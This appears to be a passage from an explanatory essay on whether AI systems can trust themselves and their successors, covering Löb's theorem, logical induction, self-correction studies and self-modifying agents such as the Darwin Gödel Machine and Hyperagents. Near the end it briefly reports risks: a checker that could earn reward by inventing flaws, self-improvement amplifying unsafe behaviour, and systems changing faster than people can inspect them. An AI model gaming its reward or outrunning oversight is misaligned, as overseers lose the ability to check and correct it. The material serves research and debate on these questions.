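In the first, the machine needs a general claim, "A(n) is true for every number n", and has proved that S proves each instance, but it still may not be able to prove the general claim. Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof in S that 0 = 1". S can show that it proves every instance. If n isn't the number of such a proof, a finite check establishes this. If it is, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But the general claim is that S is consistent, which S can't prove. The new rule doesn't help, because it requires a proof that S proves the general claim, and the machine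 has only a proof that S proves each instance.

In the second case, the machine has proved "P or □P" without proving either half. Either half alone would permit the action, but the combined sentence is neither P nor □P.

Weaver shows that a cruder rule, ignoring every "S proves" in a sentence, would turn truths into falsehoods. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent". Without the words about proving, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it is inconsistent", which implies that it is inconsistent.

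Weaver's own solution adds a new term, "assertible", for claims that have a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include the following:

- If P, then P is assertible.
- If every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the general claim.
- If "P or Q" is assertible, then P is assertible or Q is assertible.

Weaver also adds an axiom that all the main axioms are assertible. The enlarged system proves that every one of its theorems is assertible. If the machine may act on any assertible claim, it handles all the cases above correctly. For example, suppose the machine proves "P or □P". If P holds, the first axiom makes P assertible, and if □P holds, P is assertible because it is a theorem.

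This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the system has no general step from "P is assertible" to P. It also gives up the assumption that every claim either is assertible or isn't. If either were restored, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would produce a contradiction. Weaver proves that if the original system S is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible. The designer still has to believe that S is sound and decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act.

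Simply telling a machine to trust its successors can fail in a different way. *Embedded Agency* describes the procrastination paradox, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason put tasks off forever. Suppose a machine has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that tomorrow's machine will either press the button or prove that a later machine will, so it can safely leave the button alone today. Every later machine reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. No machine runs into a contradiction, because on any given day a later machine might still press it.

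### Trusting one's own probabilities

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about proof, so a reasoner that is less than certain of its beliefs might escape them. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a system to describe its own probabilities consistently. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth. The theorem shows that a consistent system can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form the sentence "This sentence is not true."

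The system in the 2013 result assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. It obeys a reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the system gives a sentence a probability of 70%, it is certain that this probability lies between 69.9% and 70.1%, and equally certain of any narrower range around 70%. It need not be certain that the figure is exactly 70%, and this small gap in its certainty prevents a paradox.

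Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 50%". If P(G) were 40%, the system would be certain that P(G) was below 50%, and therefore certain of G, which would make P(G) 100%. If P(G) were 60%, the system would be certain that G was false, which would make P(G) 0%. P(G) must therefore be exactly 50%. The system is then certain that P(G) is extremely close to 50%, and assigns a 50% chance that it is slightly below.

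This result shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't provide a way to compute them. It also concerns self-description, so a reasoner could report all its probabilities perfectly and still have no reason to think they were any good.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that a computer can in principle run and that trusts its later beliefs. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each "day" as a slow theorem-prover supplies proved results. Each probability acts as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so at a probability of 70%, traders can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy and risking a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues call any reasoner that meets this condition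 a logical inductor.

A logical inductor working from Peano arithmetic learns to trust it in a limited sense. For example, on day n it estimates the probability that no proof of up to 10ⁿ symbols reaches a contradiction, and this estimate approaches 100% as n increases. The same is true if a much faster-growing function replaces 10ⁿ, as long as a computer can calculate it. A logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems that a program can list efficiently, often long before anybody could find the contradictions. A program that just assumed every system was consistent until somebody found a contradiction could match the first result but not this one. The inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length, so these results don't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

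Logical inductors also learn their own probabilities, with errors that shrink towards zero. They handle sentences like G much as the 2013 system does. Suppose a sentence states that the inductor will give it a probability below 80% on a certain day. If the price that day were 70 cents, the sentence would be true, and traders would buy a sure dollar for 70 cents. At 90 cents, the sentence would be false, and they would sell. Over a series of such sentences, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

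Trust in one's future beliefs is harder to define. One requirement is that a reasoner's probability for a claim today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If it thinks it is equally likely to end up at 90% or at 30%, it should be at 60% now. Logical inductors come to satisfy this requirement, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that it isn't enough for trust. Suppose a reasoner is at 50% today and expects that tomorrow it will be certain the claim is true if it is actually false, and certain the claim is false if it is actually true. The average is still 50%, so the requirement is met, even though the reasoner expects tomorrow's belief to be wrong.

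The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

today's probability of φ, given that the later probability of φ will be above p, is at least about p

So if an inductor now gives a claim a 30% probability, but learns that it will give the claim over 95% after more reasoning, it moves to at least about 95% immediately, without needing the details of that reasoning. The machine in the chemical plant lacked something close to this ability.

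The theorem doesn't require the inductor to adopt its later probability for a paradoxical sentence. Suppose a sentence states that the inductor's later probability for that sentence will be below 50%. If the inductor learns that this probability will be exactly 50%, it should conclude that the sentence is false rather than assign it 50%. The theorem therefore applies to later probabilities that the inductor can observe only to limited precision.

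Logical induction does not provide certainty, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be. It uses computation inefficiently and has no method for selecting what to reason about. It also forms beliefs without choosing actions, so further work would have to connect its self-trust to the decision to approve a successor.

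### Later work

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) continued the older, proof-based approach. Soares and Benja Fallenstein had shown earlier that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic properties. The 2014 paper describes one such environment, a diagram of causes and effects with a specific structure. According to *Embedded Agency*, results of this kind had so far covered only limited decision rules, such as accepting any option that is good enough.

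*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Replacing "S proves" with "the agent knows" in Löb's proof turns the three properties into familiar assumptions about an ideal reasoner. It knows every theorem of the logic, it knows what follows from what it knows, and it satisfies KK. Most logics of knowledge also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can form sentences like L, Löb's argument then proves every sentence. Logics of belief don't assume that beliefs are true, but assuming that the agent never believes a contradiction is enough to produce the same result.

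This affects a machine that can reason about its own sentences, but not the thermostat in Fagin and colleagues' model, because the model's basic language can't express sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

A third line of work concerns when an agent would want to change itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes and tries to extend a theorem by Abram Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about agents that choose their actions as parts of a single overall policy. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to its best other option. One assumption is logical omniscience, so the agent has nothing to learn from a successor that thinks for longer. The paper replaces omniscience with learning and argues that any preference for self-modification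 shrinks to zero on average over time.

### Machines that don't rely on proof

One objection is that nobody builds machines like the one in the chemical plant. Developers usually approve a new model because it does well on tests, and a language model's reasoning is rarely a formal proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from concluding, on good evidence, that its successor is 99.9% likely to be safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses reasoners that revise their estimates in response to arguments weaker than proofs. If such a reasoner trusted itself, an argument that a convincing argument exists would be enough to change its estimate. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet understands such a reasoner clearly enough to test the idea.

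One reason for wanting proof anyway is that small risks add up. If each change has a 99.9% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 changes in a row are all safe is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, each change would have to be about 99.999% safe. A machine that modifies itself often may need more confidence than tests can easily give. This is a reason to prove particular properties of a change where possible, which Löb's theorem allows, but it doesn't require the machine to prove that all its own reasoning is sound.

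Research on tiling has also moved towards the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. Demski's project description in *Seeking Collaborators* includes this question and treats self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a research training programme, describes a version with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

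Under the theorems, a machine that does use proof can still check any finished proof, its own or another's, and be as sure of the result as it is of the axioms. But it can't turn this confidence in individual results into a proof that it will never go wrong.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case, because an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. A proof in another system depends on that system's assumptions. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but ZFC assumes much more, so the proof gives little reassurance to someone who doubts Peano arithmetic. To judge whether a machine reasons well, people need evidence that would probably be different if it reasoned badly, such as its record on questions whose answers they can check.

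## Would it help a machine improve itself?

A machine that rewrites its own program needs a way to decide which changes to keep. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would make a change only after proving it beneficial. Löb's theorem limits a machine's ability to prove that its own proofs are sound, and in practice nobody can prove that a typical change to a complicated AI system will help. Recent self-improving systems therefore rely on the machine's own assessment of a change, an outside test, or both.

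### Why progress depends on judgement

Suppose that 30% of the changes a system proposes would help it by one unit and the other 70% would harm it by one unit. The system accepts 80% of the helpful changes and a share h of the harmful ones. Its average gain per proposal is

0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × h

If h is 20%, the average gain per proposal is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. If h is 50%, it is 0.24 − 0.35 = −0.11. Over 100 proposals, the system with the lower h gains 10 units and the other loses 11, although both recognise helpful changes equally well. A system stops improving once h reaches about 34%.

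Judging proposed changes can also get harder as a system improves. After it has made the obvious improvements, perhaps only 15% of its proposals would help. If it still accepted 20% of the harmful ones, it would lose an average of 0.05 units per proposal. So a system may have to get better at judging changes just to keep improving.

### Learning how to learn

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires a machine to manage its own learning. They have in mind agents, which are language models with tools and memory that carry out tasks. In Nelson and Narens's terms, learning itself is the object level here, and the meta-level has three parts:

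- **Knowledge** covers the agent's own abilities, what different tasks demand, and which ways of learning suit them.
- **Planning** means choosing what to learn and how to learn it.
- **Evaluation** means tracking progress and working out whether the plan was any good.

Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport. The athlete knows they have good endurance but poor agility, plans to master basic drills before harder ones, and records how many passes succeed. When practising alone stops helping, they look for a coach.

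In most self-improving agents, people have chosen the problems, the training method and the measure of success in advance. STaR, for instance, attempts reasoning problems its designers chose, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition. Metacognition is intrinsic if the agent makes such decisions itself as it learns, even though people wrote its original program.

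They expect fixed procedures to fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows the procedure. For example, a method that works for reasoning problems with known answers may not work for fine motor skills. For the second case, they cite a 2024 study by Song, Zhang and others in which fixed loops became less effective as models' ability to solve problems outpaced their ability to check the solutions.

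Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, falls between the two kinds. It writes each new skill as a short program and stores it for later use.

| Part of metacognition | What happens in Voyager |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent tracks its skills and assesses possible tasks |
| Planning what to learn | The agent picks tasks that are new to it but learnable |
| Planning how to learn | The designers fixed one method for every task |
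| Evaluation | The agent counts new skills and items, but doesn't review its way of learning |

Voyager did better than a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts. This suggests having information about its own skills helped it choose what to learn next. But Minecraft also makes progress easy to check, because an item is either in the player's inventory or it isn't. Liu and van der Schaar describe their case studies as preliminary and call for systematic comparisons.

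### Correcting one's own answers

Revising an answer is the simplest change a model can make, and in 2023 models were bad at it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

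Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score on the mathematics questions rose to 97.5%. It stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, which the model couldn't prevent by itself. On multiple-choice questions, a model with this help could even raise its score just by guessing again.

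Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task with set constraints, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues explained the task properly at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) attributed the problem to models' difficulty finding mistakes, since they could fix a mistake once told where it was. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no study in which a model had successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training.

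Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, provided such training. Their model answered a mathematics problem twice, with an instruction in between to fix any error there might be. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. The researchers therefore added a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

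bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the model gains α by fixing a mistake and loses α by changing a right answer to a wrong one. An earlier training stage improved the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Mistakes fixed | Right answers spoiled |
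|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The model fixed only slightly more mistakes than before. Most of the improvement in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which corresponds to lowering h in the earlier calculation. The model had no access to the correct answers during the final test, so this gain came from its own judgement, though that judgement had been trained using an outside answer checker.

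### What reasoning training changed

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed that models often fail to use an ability they already have. Tsui put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own response, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own response / share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 60% of mistakes in a user's message, but only 21% of the same mistakes in its own response, has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own response. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

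Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most examples used to train ordinary assistants contain no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", whereas text from reasoning models contains many. This would help explain a result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). When the researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, all the models recovered some of the time, but only the reasoning model R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy.

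Inserted mistakes may be easier to notice than a model's own. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because of gaps in their knowledge, which rereading would not fill.

Reasoning models often check their work, but the checks rarely change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the checks confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The checks made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

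Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on reasoning that contained either one or six candidate answers. The models trained on six were about 4 points more accurate, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. So reasoning training seems to have improved problem solving much more than self-correction. But Kang and colleagues didn't count mistakes that a model detected before it reached its first answer, so they probably underestimated how much monitoring helps.

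More targeted training can make the checks more useful. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained models on their own successful critiques, which improved both their accuracy and their corrections. However, selecting those critiques required knowing the correct answers, and models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little. *Reflective Recovery* (September 2026) still reported that language models commonly struggle to recognise their own mistakes, though it cited studies from 2024 and 2025.

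### Changing one's own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, built from a language model and a small program that gives it tools. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
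3. The agent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The language model itself never changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

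Most of the evaluation came from outside tests. Reading logs to find a weakness is a form of self-assessment, but the logs came from those tests, and the test scores determined which agents were likely to have descendants. The archive also reduced the harm from bad judgement, because a new agent could be built from an earlier version that worked better. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, one bad change made further progress harder.

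The improvements don't seem to have depended much on knowledge of any one model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original agent and 59.5% in the best one. Better editing tools would help many models, but fixes for one model's specific weaknesses probably wouldn't transfer as well.

Selecting agents by their scores can exaggerate progress. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set. Part of a top score on a small test probably comes from luck or a good fit with those particular tasks.

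### Changing the way one improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its agents' code, but not the procedure that turned test logs into proposed changes. That limit mattered less for coding than it would for a task like writing poetry, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements into one program, and the system can edit all of it. This system revises how it learns, which Liu and van der Schaar (2025) had found few if any agents doing. Zhang and Zhao's team tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Higher scores are better on both tasks, and scores on the paper task range from 0 to 1. The figures for the four systems are medians of five runs.

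| | Predicting paper decisions | Designing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure editable | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Every version received scores from the same kind of outside test, so the tests alone can't explain why the editable version did so much better than the fixed one. However, the editable version's advantage over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant. The system seems to have done work on itself that engineers would otherwise have had to do. Some of that work was basic, such as fixing the answer format that had caused the starting agent to score 0.0 on papers.

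The system also built something like metacognition for itself. One version wrote a program that recorded every agent's score and compared recent averages with earlier ones. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, version 66 was accepting 94% of papers because an earlier attempt to make the reviewer less harsh had gone too far. This self-knowledge is a track record based on figures from outside tests.

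The improvement procedure was also useful on a new task. The researchers froze it and applied it to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Over five runs of 50 rounds each, the best agents it produced had a median score of 0.620, compared with 0.0 for the original procedure. Transferring only the part that did the earlier tasks gave a median gain of 0.100. But when the researchers let the whole system keep changing for 200 rounds, it reached 0.610 from the original starting point and 0.640 from the transferred one, which was not a significant difference. The transferred procedure sped up early progress, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a better final score.

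*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors: the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as systems that can edit their own improvement procedures.

### If good tests exist, why bother with self-knowledge?

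These results support a serious objection to Liu and van der Schaar. If an outside test reliably rejects harmful changes, a machine can improve without knowing anything about itself. In the earlier calculation, a test that passed 80% of the helpful changes and none of the harmful ones would give a gain of 0.24 per proposal, more than twice the better self-judge's gain.

But a test can only evaluate the changes that are proposed. Suppose a system that understands its own weaknesses makes proposals that are helpful 50% of the time instead of 30%. Even with the imperfect judge that accepts 20% of harmful changes, its gain rises from 0.10 to 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Better proposals also reduce the amount of testing needed, which can be slow. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

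The other reply is that many goals have no reliable test. No program can test whether Willa's advice to her children worked. Even the paper-review test measured only agreement with conferences' decisions, not whether a paper is good.

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are an intermediate case, because there is no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to call it correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They trained the model with a reward that was 76% for the quality of the proof and 24% for an accurate, well-justified self-assessment. If the justification is sound, the reward works out as follows:

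| | Model rates its proof complete | Model rates its proof fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is complete | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Proof is fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |

The model therefore does best by writing a good proof and recognising that it is good, but it also gains by admitting a failure. After training, it could revise a proof repeatedly until it found nothing more to fix. The proofs improved with more revisions, and the ones it rated highest were better than its average proof. With a much larger search, in which the same model wrote and checked the proofs, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

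This is the best evidence here that self-assessment can drive improvement when no outside test is available at the time. But the ability to self-assess again came from outside. Mathematicians graded the proofs used to train the first checker. They also graded its criticisms, because it could otherwise earn full reward by giving a proof the right score and inventing the flaws. Automatic labels fully replaced human ones only in the last two rounds of training.

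Experts also largely agree on the standards for proofs. It is much less clear how a machine could learn to judge its own progress at giving family advice. Self-improvement also tends to take a machine into unfamiliar areas, where Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence was least reliable. A machine could keep judging that it was improving in those areas when anyone else would say it was getting worse.

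### Dividing the work between people and machines

Liu and van der Schaar don't recommend leaving everything to the agent. It might get stuck in a loop of useless learning or drift away from human values. But if people make every decision about what it learns, they limit how fast it can improve. They suggest three ways to divide the work:

- **Shared responsibility.** People and the agent oversee learning together, each doing the parts they are better at.
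- **Hierarchical guidance.** People set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them.
- **Gradual handoff.** People start in control and give the agent more freedom as it becomes more capable, trustworthy and transparent.

The main Hyperagents experiments are close to hierarchical guidance, because the researchers chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for selecting which agents to build on, and the system couldn't change any of them. A gradual handoff would be harder to manage, because people would need to know when the agent's judgement about its own learning was good enough. Liu and van der Schaar point out that this may require comparing the agent's decisions with better ones it could have made, and that the tests would have to change as the agent changed.

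Better self-improvement could also speed up dangerous abilities. A machine that finds and fills gaps in its skills can get better at breaking into computers as well as at medicine. Herd's argument that metacognition could do more good than harm depends on metacognition improving faster than other abilities, but here its purpose is to improve those other abilities.

Outside tests don't remove this danger if they measure only performance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify bad behaviour from one generation to the next. They suggest including safety in the scores, so that the same process would favour safer agents. Both teams ran their agents in isolated environments and recorded the changes, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect such safeguards to become harder to maintain as systems grow more capable. They also think systems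 could eventually change faster than people can inspect them. In preliminary experiments, they have already let a system modify the rule that selects which agents to build on.
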